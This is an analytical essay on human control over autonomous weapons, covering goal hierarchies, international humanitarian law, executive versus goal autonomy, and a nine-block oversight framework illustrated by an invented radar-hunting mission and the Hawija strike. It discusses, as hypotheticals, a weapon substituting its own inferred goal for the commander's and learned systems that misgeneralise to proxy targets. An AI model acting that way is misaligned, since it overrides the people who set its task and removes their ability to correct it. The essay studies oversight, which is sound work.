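# Control over the goals of autonomous weapons

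## Autonomous weapons and the goals they are given

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Selecting a target means identifying a particular object or person for attack, and engaging it means applying force. This wording follows the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023). Sari notes in *Target Selection by AWS* (2026) that most other definitions are based on the same two functions. The description that governments use in United Nations talks is too.

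*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes how these weapons work. After activation, sensors measure heat, shape, speed, radio signals or similar features, and the weapon applies force when the readings match a general description of a type of target. The person who activated it therefore does not know exactly what it will strike, or when, or where. A weapon can be autonomous in this sense without artificial intelligence. Landmines are examples, as are the automatic guns that defend warships against incoming missiles, some of which date from the 1970s. Software that only steers a weapon, or keeps it locked on to a target a person has already picked, does not make it autonomous.

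The Harpy, a loitering munition made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), is a standard example. A cross between a drone and a missile, it circles over an area until it detects signals from an enemy air-defence radar, then dives into the radar. IAI calls it a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system" in the brochure *HARPY* (2025) and says on its website that a crew can launch it without knowing beforehand where the radar is. Makers have a reason to advertise autonomy, but outside observers describe the Harpy similarly. The Center for European Policy Analysis reports that it can search for up to nine hours and attack without human supervision.

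Unlike an autonomous weapon, a remotely piloted drone has an operator who watches its camera picture, picks the target and releases the weapon. The US Department of Defense calls an intermediate class semi-autonomous. These weapons find, track and home in on targets by themselves, but engage only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a certain model.

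The line between autonomous weapons and other weapons is not firm. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an analysis from July 2026, describes a drone swarm that a brigade sends against one tank formation, which has scattered by the time the swarm arrives. Nobody has settled whether the swarm may then hunt for individual tanks. Whether a weapon is autonomous also depends partly on how its owners choose to run it. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drones as able to carry out a whole mission under an operator who can step in, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision to engage.

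In his chapter *Bounded Autonomy*, the human-factors researcher Schraagen doubts that autonomous weapons are deeply different from other weapons. He argues that people program the target parameters of a loitering munition just as they choose the target of a guided missile, so both are ultimately under human control. He is right about the programming, but someone who writes a description of radars cannot check the target before firing, as they could with a single chosen radar. They have to trust that whatever fits the description will be a proper target. Operators of ship-defence guns, for example, set limits on the speed and angle of approach of the objects to be shot down, and the guns will destroy a friendly object that falls within those limits, even though no operator wants that.

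### From political aim to computed number

The word "goal" can therefore mean the result that people intend or the version of it that someone has encoded in the machine. Each can be described at several levels of detail, which an invented mission will illustrate throughout. A commander sends an armed uncrewed aircraft to destroy air-defence radars in a 20 km by 20 km area within two hours. The radars are mounted on lorries, so they can move. The aircraft selects and engages them without a person approving each attack.

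| Level of the goal | In the invented radar mission | Who normally decides |
|---|---|---|
| Political aim | Stop the enemy's air raids on the country's ports | The government |
| Mission | Make it safe for the country's own aircraft to reach the enemy's air bases | The senior commander of the operation |
| Task | Destroy mobile air-defence radars in the square within two hours | The commander who sends the aircraft, with a planning staff |
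| Target criteria | Radar signals of listed types, coming from inside the square | Intelligence and technical staff, who describe the radar types, and mission planners, who choose among them |
| Computed quantity | A score for how closely a received signal matches a stored one | Engineers, often years earlier |

Each level of command translates the goal into more specific terms for the level below. The government sets a policy aim, which gives a pilot or a programmer very little guidance. The senior commander turns that aim into an intended military result and explains it to subordinates in a statement of commander's intent, a short account of the operation's purpose and the situation that should exist when it ends. Subordinates can then adapt when the plan fails, because they know what it was meant to achieve. Rules of engagement pass down the same chain of command. These orders state when,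 where and against whom a force may use weapons, and they can be stricter than the law. For example, they might forbid attacks near a border.

Armed forces organise much of this translation through the targeting process. In the Netherlands it has six phases: the commander's intent and objectives, the development of targets, the analysis of available weapons, the commander's decision and assignment of forces, the planning and execution of the mission, and an assessment of the result. Schraagen points out that such a process may occupy hundreds of people for months. At the end, the aircraft receives an order made up of tasks, conditions and constraints. Roorda argues in *NATO's Targeting Process* (2015) that the critical human decisions are when and how to use the weapon in the conditions of the moment. He concludes that people may lawfully use such weapons in many situations if they go on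 making those decisions and follow steps like NATO's.

The last two rows of the table differ from the others because a machine has to be able to use them. An officer understands "air-defence radar", but the aircraft's computer needs measurable features, such as a signal's frequency and pulse rhythm, and a rule for how closely they must match. Some of the people who supply these may never hear of the mission, yet an engineer who sets the match threshold at the factory helps decide what the aircraft will attack over that square.

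Each level stands in for the one above it, but one can succeed while the other fails. If the enemy crews hear that the aircraft is coming and switch off their radars for two hours, it receives no signals and destroys nothing, so the task fails. Yet while the radars are off, the country's own aircraft may well get through, which was the point of the mission. If the enemy instead sets out cheap transmitters that imitate a radar, the aircraft finds close matches and destroys them one after another. The computed score is high, but the real radars are untouched.

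NATO's official definition of autonomy describes a system that functions "in accordance with desired goals" within programmed parameters. Schraagen observes that the definition leaves open who sets those goals. In the radar mission, people set the goals at every level, with different people responsible for each. The aircraft has only executive autonomy, the freedom to choose the means to a goal that someone else has set.

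### How a machine pursues a goal

Most machines that pursue a goal do so through a feedback loop, and a thermostat is the simplest familiar case. Someone sets the dial to 20 degrees, which is the goal. A thermometer measures the room at 17. The thermostat takes the difference:

difference = goal − measurement = 20 − 17 = 3 degrees

When the room is too cold, the thermostat corrects the temperature by switching on the heating, then keeps measuring and correcting until the difference is zero. If someone opens a window, this loop makes up for the lost heat, even though the thermostat has no information about the window. If a child turns the dial to 30 degrees, the loop will hold the room at that temperature, because it has no way to correct the setting.

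A homing missile runs the same loop much faster. Its seeker, the sensor in its nose, measures the direction of the target. In the simplest design, the goal is to keep the angle between that direction and the missile's path at zero. If the seeker finds the target 4 degrees to the left, the fins steer the missile left and the seeker measures again. This repeats many times a second until impact, so the missile turns when the target does. The journalist Lipton (2023) gives the example of the American AIM-120, an air-to-air missile whose radar seeker refines its course towards an enemy plane, and notes that crews generally cannot recall such weapons after firing.

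This loop closes the distance to whatever the seeker has fixed on, so it does not choose the target either. The US Department of Defense counts homing missiles that lock on only after launch as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures to fire them so that, when the seeker switches on, the targets the crews selected are most likely the only ones within its reach.

Before it starts steering, the aircraft in the radar mission has an extra step, in which it compares each signal it receives with stored ones and takes a close enough match as its target. It then uses a second comparison to steer towards that target. Both comparisons use numbers that people supplied before take-off, and neither includes the commander's reason for wanting the radars gone. People compare the result with that reason when they decide whether to send another aircraft. Their loop takes hours or days, while the one in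 the aircraft takes a fraction of a second.

Governments have long argued over how much of this people must control themselves. The best-known term in the debate is "meaningful human control", the requirement that people keep real control over the use of force, which is defined in several ways. Forty-two states called for meaningful human control in a joint statement in September 2025, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. The United States asks instead for "appropriate levels of human judgment". *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) finds that those who use the rival phrases all accept the need for some human control but disagree over how and when people should exercise it.

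One contributor to the ICRC's law and policy blog, where authors do not speak for the organisation, defines meaningful control broadly, as control that ensures an operation ends as the commander intended and within the law, whether a person or software does the work. On that view, the aircraft's software is a form of human control because people wrote it. This is persuasive as long as those people could foresee how the software would behave, but much less so for a weapon that keeps learning after launch. The ICRC itself wants a treaty to ban weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

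### The legal duties in attack

International humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, puts three main duties on people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack. Boulanin and colleagues state them as follows.

- **Distinction.** Attackers must distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives. They may direct attacks only against combatants, civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives.
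- **Proportionality.** They must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precautions.** They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose means and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be disproportionate.

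The duties fall on people whatever the weapon, but an autonomous weapon changes when people can carry them out. Lawyers disagree about when an attack with such a weapon begins. Some say it begins only when the weapon detects or selects a target. Boulanin and colleagues say it begins at activation, because from then on anything in the area that fits the target criteria is in danger. The ICRC agrees and concludes that commanders must judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, over the whole area and for the whole time it is active. In the radar mission, that means judging possible strikes at any point in 400 square kilometres, at any moment in two hours.

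Distinction is the easiest of the three for the radar mission. An air-defence radar is a military objective by its nature, and it will still be one when the aircraft finds it. A bridge is harder, because it is a civilian object that becomes a military objective only in certain circumstances, such as while troops are using it, and those circumstances can change between launch and attack.

Proportionality is harder to judge, even for radars. A radar on a lorry may be in an empty field when the aircraft takes off and beside a block of flats an hour later. It is still a lawful target, but striking it could now do far more harm to civilians. The commander cannot know at launch where the aircraft will find the radar, and there is no agreed formula that a computer could use to weigh civilian lives against military advantage. The duty to cancel an attack is also difficult to carry out in practice.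 Someone has to notice that the radar has moved next to the flats and still be able to contact the aircraft, or the planners must have foreseen the case and instructed the aircraft to hold its fire.

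## The difference between controlling the goal and controlling the means

Calling a weapon autonomous does not specify what it is free to decide or whose control it is free from. The cognitive scientist Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, argued that autonomy is always relative to both. *From Automaticity to Autonomy* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2003) expresses this as a formula, "x is autonomous about μ with respect to y", where x is an agent (a person or machine that acts), μ is the goal it has to achieve, and y is someone who might otherwise control it.

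In the radar mission, the aircraft is autonomous from the commander in choosing the order in which it attacks the radars, but not in choosing the search area, which the commander fixed. If it navigates by satellite, it also depends on the people who run the satellites. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004) make the general point in *Founding Autonomy* that an agent depends on others if it is not autonomous from them for a given goal and a resource it needs. Calling a weapon "fully autonomous" therefore conveys little unless the writer also specifies what it is autonomous about and from whom.

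Writers on weapons have borrowed three types of autonomy from this work. Executive autonomy covers only the means, such as the aircraft's choice of route. An agent with goal autonomy sets its own goals. The aircraft would have goal autonomy if it could stop pursuing radars and pursue something else for its own reasons. Social autonomy, as they use the term, means pursuing a goal without the help of other agents, such as a second drone that relays signals.

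These terms have shifted in meaning. In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999), an agent with executive autonomy decides only how to carry out a fully specified plan. Choosing the plan is "planning autonomy", which is closer to what the weapons debate now calls executive autonomy. Social autonomy originally meant autonomy from other agents. *On Autonomy*, a set of lecture slides by the computer scientist Omicini, lists Castelfranchi's conditions for its full form: the agent's goals do not come from anyone else's will, it adopts another agent's goal only to serve its own, and nobody can rewrite its goals directly. A weapon that met these conditions could refuse an order, so no armed force would want one.

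### The executive-autonomy argument

The best-known argument using these types is that even a fully autonomous weapon has at most executive autonomy. It holds even on a strict definition that two Dutch government advisory bodies gave in 2015. They defined such a weapon as one that attacks whatever matches predefined criteria, after a person has deployed it knowing that nobody can stop the attack once it starts. People still wrote the criteria and decided to deploy the weapon, which it cannot do for itself. The weapon chooses only the means, and its surroundings narrow that choice further. Over open sea, for instance, it may meet no civilians.

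Others hold much the same view. Omicini reproduces a 2011 US Department of Defense plan for unmanned systems that sets out four levels of autonomy. Even at the top level, "fully autonomous", the system receives its goals from people and turns them into tasks. Schraagen separates "mission autonomy", which covers what a system should do and within which constraints, from "platform autonomy", which covers selecting and engaging targets. He assigns mission autonomy to people. He also reports that Kaber, another human-factors researcher, thinks AI can form subgoals but not the top-level goal.

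The argument is a reply to the fear that a machine will pick its own wars. Even on this argument, people lose control over a weapon to the extent that it chooses its own means. The framework of nine control points in the next section starts from that loss.

But the definition nearly contains the conclusion. If an autonomous weapon is by definition one that people deploy with criteria they have written, nobody needs to examine a machine to know that it lacks goal autonomy. The definition fits a weapon like the Harpy well. In other cases, how reassuring the argument is depends on what counts as a goal and on whether people set the one the machine pursues.

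### Goals at one level, means at another

The argument's example is a drone whose operator enters the coordinates of a destination and leaves the route to the drone. The example labels the route as μ, the goal, and the destination as a given, then classes the drone as having executive autonomy because it is free only in its means. These labels are inconsistent, because the route is a means only if the destination is the goal, and if the route is the goal, the drone has set its own goal. An easy fix is to use μ for whatever the agent is free to decide and to state separately which goal that decision serves.

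Goals and means are easy to confuse because most goals are also means to something else. Destroying radars is the aircraft's goal, but for the senior commander it is a means to safe skies. Diving at a particular lorry is in turn a means for the aircraft and the goal of its steering loop. *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (Castelfranchi, 2011) distinguishes terminal goals, or ends, from instrumental goals, which an agent pursues for the sake of a higher goal and which take their value from it. In these terms, any goals that the weapon forms for itself are instrumental and serve an end that people gave it.

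In that form, the argument is sound for most existing weapons, but it sets no upper limit on what a machine may decide. The radar mission, for example, could have started from a goal at any of several levels.

| Goal that people set | What they leave to the aircraft |
|---|---|
| Dive into the transmitter at this map reference | Steering |
| Destroy air-defence radars in the square within two hours | Which radars to attack, in what order, when and from which direction |
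| Make it safe for the country's own aircraft to reach the enemy's air bases | All of that, and what kinds of target to attack: radars, missile launchers, command posts or the crews in their barracks |
| Stop the enemy's air raids on the country's ports | All of that, and whether to attack air bases, fuel depots or aircraft factories, anywhere in the enemy's country |

In every row, people set the goal and the aircraft has only executive autonomy. But in the last row, the aircraft would make choices that a general staff and a government normally make.

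Falcone and Castelfranchi offer a better measure. They call a delegation closed when the person delegating specifies the task completely, and open when that person specifies only part of it, perhaps just the result. On their account, an agent becomes more autonomous as the task becomes less specific, as the person checks less, and as the agent makes more of the decisions. They say people often delegate openly because they do not know enough about local conditions to specify the task fully. The commander is in this position, since the radars move and nobody can supply a map reference for them. Falcone and Castelfranchi also warn that a more capable delegate is more likely to come up with something other than what the person expected.

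### Machines that plan and machines that learn

Suppose the aircraft can make plans, and an anti-aircraft gun protects the radar it has found. It might form the subgoal of destroying the gun first. Castelfranchi's 2011 account lists planning among the sources of instrumental goals, so destroying the gun counts as a means and the executive-autonomy argument still holds. But the aircraft is now about to attack something that nobody put on its list. A defender of the argument can answer that planners should forbid strikes on anything outside the target criteria. That would work, but then the prohibition, rather than the commander's choice of the original goal, protects people near the gun.

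A machine that departs from its task to help its commander is harder to classify. Falcone and Castelfranchi describe several ways a delegate can do this. In the most extreme, "hyper-critical help", it acts on an interest that the client had not considered, and neither performs the task nor fully achieves the result. For example, the software on an aircraft sent to destroy radars might work out why the commander wants them gone, and bomb an air base instead. The aircraft has no ends of its own, so it lacks goal autonomy in the full sense, but it has replaced the goal that the commander set. "Executive autonomy" therefore seems the wrong term, and the distinction between the two types includes no better one.

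A system that uses machine learning may learn the wrong goal. The 2011 US plan says that such systems can develop modified strategies for themselves to reach a goal that people direct, which assumes that they have learned the intended goal. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments on what researchers call goal misgeneralisation. The trained systems could still find their way around after their surroundings changed, but they pursued something that had merely accompanied the reward in training.

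The equivalent in the radar mission might be an aircraft trained on pictures in which a certain generator lorry always stood beside the radar. The aircraft could learn to look for the generator, which may also power a field hospital. The commander ordered an attack on radars, and the engineers meant to encode that. Nobody chose generators as the target, and it would be odd to say that the aircraft chose them freely. This is the most damaging of the objections because it challenges the premise that people set the weapon's goal. They set the intended goal, but the machine may encode a different one that nobody set.

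Defenders can reduce the problem by ruling out weapons that keep learning after launch. Schraagen discusses a definition by Taddeo and Blanchard under which an autonomous weapon may be able to change the rules that govern its own behaviour. He expects commanders to reject such a weapon as unpredictable, and responsible commanders probably would. A ban on learning in the field would keep the software as it was at launch, including any wrong goal it had learned at the factory. To correct such a goal, engineers have to test the software in conditions unlike those of its training, for example with generators that have no radar near them.

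### Two ways to destroy the same radar

Even an encoded goal that exactly matches what the commander meant does not determine how the weapon will behave. For example, the radar lorry has stopped beside a block of flats. Intelligence staff know that the crew moves every half hour and that the next stop is usually a field outside the town. The aircraft can dive at once or circle until the lorry reaches the field.

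Whether the weapon dives at once or waits, it destroys a radar of a listed type, inside the square and within two hours, so it reaches the goal equally well. Waiting is lawful. Diving at once may kill thirty residents and would breach the legal duty to take precautions, because waiting is feasible and would spare them. It might also be disproportionate.

Adding the law to the goal, as in "destroy the radars lawfully", still requires control over the means. Among people the addition changes little, since the commander presumably meant that all along. But the aircraft's computer cannot apply a word like "lawfully", so planners would have to replace it with something measurable, such as "do not strike within 300 metres of a building on the map". That is a good rule, but it controls the means because it limits where and when the aircraft may strike. Someone has to exercise such control, and the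 dispute is over whether they can do all of it before launch.

### Control before launch and control during the attack

The ethicist Wood (2026) argues that people can keep meaningful control of an "off-the-loop" weapon, one that nobody can guide or override after launch. In his view, they can do this by setting its parameters, limiting where and when they deploy it, and tying each deployment to a distinct human decision.

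Wood describes three ways to limit what an autonomous weapon might do. The first is through its hardware. A weapon that carries one grenade cannot bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. The second is through the users' choice of time and place. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon whose radar, sound and ground-vibration sensors can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. Its users could keep it away from building sites and farmland, or send it only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out on their machines. Finally, users can adjust how the weapon identifies targets by setting which sensors must agree, how confident a match has to be, and which markings rule out an attack.

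Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people define the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He thinks people need to be in the policy loop, not the firing loop. If a soldier wants every armoured vehicle in one grid square destroyed and understands the weapon well enough to foresee roughly what it will do, every strike in that square carries out the soldier's will. Wood compares this with throwing a grenade into a building, where the thrower controls the grenade but not each fragment.

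On the other side, the campaign group Article 36, whose co-founder Richard Moyes coined the phrase "meaningful human control", wants people to control individual attacks. Human Rights Watch agrees, and says that control over the operation as a whole is not enough. Some philosophers add that a weapon should respond to its users' moral reasons and to morally relevant changes around it, and they expect autonomous weapons to fail at this. Their best reason is that what makes a strike wrong may arise only after launch. A person who is watching can respond to it even if the planners did not foresee it and so could not account for it in the weapon's settings.

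Wood replies that this standard condemns too much. It would rule out missile defences that fire without human approval, and it would count against anti-tank mines and long-range artillery. Even a shell that scatters many small charges would fail if each charge counts as an individual attack. He adds that the law places duties on people and does not require weapons to follow moral reasons. A thermostat that cools an office on the day a sick colleague visits is still under its owner's control, and if the colleague suffers, the owner is at fault for not thinking ahead.

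The point about existing weapons is a strong argument against any rule that requires a human decision for every strike. It is a weaker argument against a more modest rule, under which someone must be able to call off an attack unless the weapon acts so briefly, or in so small a space, that nothing important is likely to change. A ship's gun that fires at missiles for a few seconds would satisfy this rule, but the radar aircraft, which searches 400 square kilometres for two hours, would not. Wood observes that circumstances can change even while a bullet is in the air, but there is very little time for that to happen. He accepts that users need more extensive precautions as the distance and delay grow.

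His approach would make the radar mission much safer for the residents of the flats. Planners could cut the time to thirty minutes, take the town out of the search area and bar strikes near mapped buildings. The enemy might respond by keeping its radars beside flats, and the commander may have to accept that military disadvantage. The approach is harder to apply to displaced families who camped in an open field that morning, because they are not on any map. If the radar lorry stops next to them, the aircraft will strike, and since nobody is watching, nobody can carry out the duty to cancel the attack.

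Wood's best answer is that a person supervising a weapon may not be in control either. He contrasts weapons that extend their users' will with systems to which people hand over their will. His main example of the latter is software that recommends targets. Officers who come to trust it more than their own judgement may approve whatever it proposes, so that a human authorises every strike but contributes almost nothing to the decision. The 2011 US plan raises another difficulty, which is that a person could in principle step in and change a fully autonomous system's goals, but perhaps only after a significant delay. These points show that adding a supervisor does not guarantee control, but not that the families in the field would be just as safe without one.

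This dispute rests on a disagreement about what control is for. Wood says that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control of the gun and is using it with gross negligence. This is hard to reconcile with his own requirement that users be able to foresee what a weapon will do. It also means that control, as he understands it, mainly identifies who must answer for the harm, while his opponents want control that prevents it. Wood treats control only as a minimum condition for a weapon to be acceptable. He assumes that users act in good faith, excludes weapons that learn in the field, and says his argument is not necessarily one in favour of using autonomous weapons.

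The two sides have also moved closer together. Wood quotes Heather Roff, who wrote one of the early papers on meaningful human control with Moyes, as saying that the idea concerns the rules and processes that people create and govern, and never required direct physical control. The two sides still disagree about whether those rules must always provide for someone who can call off the attack. Limits set before launch may well be enough for a ten-minute search over empty sea, but for a two-hour search over inhabited land, their adequacy depends on how accurately the planners guessed who would be there.

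## Nine points of control and the two gaps that autonomy opens

Setting limits before launch and supervising the flight are only two of the ways people can control a weapon. Ilse Verdiesen, a researcher with the Dutch army, developed a fuller account, the Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework, with the philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio and the computer scientist Virginia Dignum. Verdiesen (2024) presents it as a grid in *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The rows are the technical layer (the machine), the socio-technical layer (the people who work with it) and the governance layer (the institutions that oversee both). The columns are the periods before, during and after deployment.

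Verdiesen objects that most work on meaningful human control focuses on one operator and one machine. An operator might understand a weapon perfectly and still belong to an organisation in which nobody can demand an explanation from anyone. The nine-block grid therefore gives institutions their own row. Each block contains a condition for control, which Verdiesen matched with an instrument that the Dutch armed forces already use for ordinary weapons.

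| Block | Condition for control | Dutch instrument |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Governance, before | Institutions with clear roles supervise in advance | Mission mandate from the UN or NATO, which lists the mission's tasks but gives no details about weapons |
| 2. Governance, during | An institution oversees the weapon in use | Targeting process |
| 3. Governance, after | A body can demand an account and punish a poor one | Post-mission review, which informs parliament |
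| 4. Socio-technical, before | Operators know what the weapon can do and set the right limits | Rules of engagement, command relationships and area of responsibility |
| 5. Socio-technical, during | Operators understand what the weapon is doing and can supervise it | Forward air controller, who can apply different levels of control to the release of a weapon |
| 6. Socio-technical, after | Operators can inspect the weapon's behaviour and account for it | After Action Report on every use of a weapon, which goes through the military police to the public prosecutor |
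| 7. Technical, before | The machine receives the right input | Weapon control status, a setting for how tightly people control the weapon |
| 8. Technical, during | A feedback mechanism compares output with goals | Guidance, in weapons such as guided missiles |
| 9. Technical, after | People can verify and understand the output | Battle damage assessment |

### From the mandate down to the machine

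The "before" blocks form a chain in which the rules of engagement follow from the mandate and determine which weapon control settings are available. For an autonomous weapon, the chain ends with the target criteria and the other mission parameters. In the radar mission, the mandate might authorise defending the ports. The rules of engagement might then allow attacks on air-defence sites but forbid them within 10 km of the border, so the planners would draw the search square outside that strip.

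Much of the detailed work happens in the targeting process. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) uses conversations with more than fifty military practitioners to describe this process in a NATO operation. Member governments first approve broad sets of targets, such as air defences. Staff then study how the enemy's system works and which parts matter most. They check the intelligence on each proposed target and ask whether striking it would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law. The commander approves a ranked list of targets, and staff estimate the harm to civilians before a unit receives the job.

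Everyone should therefore be able to trace a target back to an objective. This is not always possible in practice, and Ekelhof quotes a warning in US Air Force doctrine that staff absorbed in the daily routine can slide into "blind target servicing". She also argues that people select targets mainly when they draw up the list, well before any weapon is in the air, and that the debate on autonomous weapons is too narrowly focused on the moment of attack.

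Her argument works best when the list names a particular airfield or refinery. The radars in the hypothetical mission move around, so the staff can approve only a type of radar and a square of land. Nobody can check the intelligence on an individual radar lorry, or estimate the harm a strike would cause around it, without knowing where it will be. The aircraft does that work instead, using little more than a radio signal.

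### From the damage back up to the mandate

After an attack, findings should travel in the opposite direction. The battle damage assessment feeds into the After Action Report, the reports feed into the post-mission review, and the review should influence the next mandate. According to Verdiesen, the lower steps work more often because the armed forces control them. They can, for example, change the rules of engagement after reading the After Action Reports.

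Lessons from the review often fail to make it back into the mandate. Verdiesen suggests that this is because the UN or NATO writes the mandate, while each country reviews its own part in the mission, and it is difficult to get one country's lessons into a text that many countries have to agree on. The Dutch government sometimes orders a second review five years after a mission, but it is not required to.

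A Dutch air strike on the Iraqi town of Hawija shows that the lower steps can fail too. In June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed a factory where Islamic State made car bombs. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Brief van de Minister van Defensie* (2025), a letter to parliament, recounts that the targeting process had begun six months earlier under American leadership. Dutch officers called Red Card Holders assessed the plan against the Dutch rules of engagement. They asked to move the attack from nine in the evening to just before midnight, because more people might be in the streets at nine. But the Dutch relied entirely on American intelligence, which had missed how much explosive the buildings contained. The secondary explosion reached far beyond the target, and at least 70 civilians died. The Dutch government maintains that the strike was lawful.

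The findings then took years to reach parliament. The commission that investigated the strike concluded that the After Action Report should have mentioned a suspicion of civilian casualties. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Brief van de Minister van Defensie* (2026) adds that parliament received a detailed account only in November 2019. The ministry also told the commission that it no longer had the original video from a flight over the site the morning after the strike, but found it in its own archives in March 2025. A second commission found no sign that anyone had withheld the video deliberately. The first commission nevertheless concluded that the ministry's conduct had unacceptably obstructed parliament's democratic control.

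Crewed aircraft carried out the Hawija strike, with people and procedures at almost every point in the grid. The Red Card Holders had the authority to object, but they could barely assess the American intelligence for themselves. Having people and procedures at a point is therefore weak evidence of control.

Verdiesen gives an invented example of findings that do return. An armed drone protects soldiers who are clearing bombs from a road. It may attack if its facial-recognition software is 99 per cent confident that the people it has found belong to an enemy group. It finds three people behind a rock, aiming weapons at the soldiers, and attacks. The review afterwards shows that the software was 100 per cent confident about two of them but only 97 per cent confident about the third. An outside auditor discovers that the software had applied the threshold to the average:

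(100 + 100 + 97) ÷ 3 = 99 per cent

The engineers correct the requirement, and a weapons review committee examines the drone before it flies again. The example shows how an engineer's small choice can change whom a weapon attacks. Learning afterwards also has limits, because the correction comes too late for the third person if the software was wrong.

The committee in the example would carry out an Article 36 review, a legal check on new weapons under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Verdiesen names nine countries with a procedure for such reviews, though the procedures vary. She proposes an international standard and more frequent reviews of autonomous weapons. These changes could bring lessons back to the engineers and the people who write target criteria. They would do less to fix the broken link at the top, because a committee that examines weapons cannot rewrite a UN mandate.

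### Where autonomy leaves the grid empty

Verdiesen applies the grid to the strict Dutch definition of an autonomous weapon, under which nobody can stop an attack after launch. The gaps are in the middle column, which covers the deployment itself. The blocks before deployment still have their instruments, because people set the criteria under rules of engagement and a mandate. After deployment, people can still assess the damage, write a report and hold a review.

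In block 5, a forward air controller can decide about a particular release of a weapon. Nobody has that role over the radar square, where the aircraft decides which lorry to strike and when. This is the socio-technical gap, the lack of a way for people to control a weapon's particular actions while it pursues its goal. It follows directly from executive autonomy, because an operator cannot choose the means if the weapon is free to choose them. The gap may be smaller if the weapon allows an operator to step in, but Verdiesen considers it an open question how well operators could supervise something so fast and complex.

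Her definitions make this gap harder to see. She takes the term "ongoing control" from research on public agencies, where it means specifying an agent's goals but not its specific actions. By that standard, the commander of the radar mission already has ongoing control. The gap appears only when we compare what the commander can do with what the forward air controller can do, and that comparison is a better basis for the argument than the definition.

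The governance gap, in block 2, is the lack of an independent institution that oversees the weapon while it is deployed. Autonomy did not create this gap. Verdiesen found no mechanism for block 2 in the academic literature even before she considered autonomous weapons. The Dutch targeting process formally fills the block, but the armed forces run that process themselves. Military courts can try soldiers who break the law, but only afterwards.

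The targeting process's place in the middle column is also doubtful. "Deployment" can mean the months troops spend abroad or the two hours one aircraft spends in the air. The targeting process continues throughout those months, so a commander can use it to change tomorrow's flight, but not to respond when a radar lorry parks beside a block of flats halfway through today's flight.

Autonomy makes the lack of outside oversight more serious because it removes witnesses. At Hawija, the pilots' own recordings showed immediately that the damage had spread beyond the target, and investigators could later question the people involved. If nobody watches an autonomous weapon, reviewers must rely on its records and whatever they can find on the ground. Verdiesen argues that without oversight in block 2 of the grid, no institution can supervise the control in block 5 or confirm that the conduct described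 in block 6 took place, which weakens the final review in block 3.

### Gaps in control and gaps in accountability

Verdiesen and her colleagues link these two gaps to the worry that nobody will answer for what an autonomous weapon does. They follow the political scientist Mark Bovens, who defines accountability as a relationship in which someone must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a court or a parliament. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the person may face consequences.

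They find three ways in which this can break down. A technical accountability gap arises when nobody can retrieve information about the machine's decisions. In a socio-technical accountability gap, the information exists, but the operators lack the skill, knowledge or motivation to interpret it. A governance accountability gap arises when no institution presses operators, commanders and engineers to explain themselves. Junior staff then also lack protection when the fault lies in decisions made above them.

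The framework pairs the missing control in block 5 with the socio-technical accountability gap, and the missing oversight in block 2 with the governance accountability gap. The two problems in each pair are related, but solving one does not necessarily solve the other. For example, an operator who studies the aircraft's log the next day may be able to explain every strike but had no chance to prevent any of them. Another operator might have an abort button but not know why the aircraft chose its target.

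Neither of the two gaps in control corresponds to the technical accountability gap, which would appear in block 9, where people are supposed to verify and understand what the weapon did. A loitering munition is hard to investigate because it destroys itself, and probably its records, when it hits the target. Unless it transmits its data first, investigators may find out what it struck but not why.

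Verdiesen acknowledges that nobody has validated the framework with a structured scientific method, and that she has applied it only to weapons that fly. There may be other gaps that the grid does not show.

### Three places for a remedy

Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum suggested three options for further study, one for each block in the middle column: a monitoring process in block 2, a mechanism for human control in block 5, or a mechanism in block 8 to control the system's goal.

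Monitoring by an independent body would give later reviewers a witness but would not necessarily stop a bad strike. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which proposes a general framework for overseeing AI systems, treats human oversight as a separate layer around the task and requires both monitoring and intervention. An inspector who watches the aircraft approach the flats but has no authority over it can only record what happens. Few armed forces, however, would let an outsider halt an attack in the middle of a battle.

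A mechanism in block 5 addresses the socio-technical gap most directly, but under the strict definition, a weapon that an operator can call off after launch is no longer fully autonomous. This remedy therefore works by giving up some of the autonomy that caused the gap. That would be an improvement for the residents of the flats but a disadvantage for the commander, who may have wanted the aircraft because it could work without a radio link that the enemy can jam.

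Both remedies can affect an attack in progress only if people can communicate with the weapon. Verdiesen's later work shows how difficult that is. She simulated a check on an autonomous surveillance drone using the Glass Box method, which compares a system's observable behaviour with norms people set beforehand. She assumed that nobody could communicate with the drone in flight, so the simulation covers only planning before the flight and evaluation after it. She still describes an instrument for block 2 as crucial future work.

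The best reason to consider block 8 is that a mechanism on board the weapon needs no link, but the weapon is a strange place from which to control a goal.

### Why put control of the goal in the feedback loop?

The goal enters the machine as input in block 7. The feedback loop in block 8 uses that goal without changing it, as a thermostat uses its temperature setting, so anyone who wants to change the goal would seem to have to do so in block 7.

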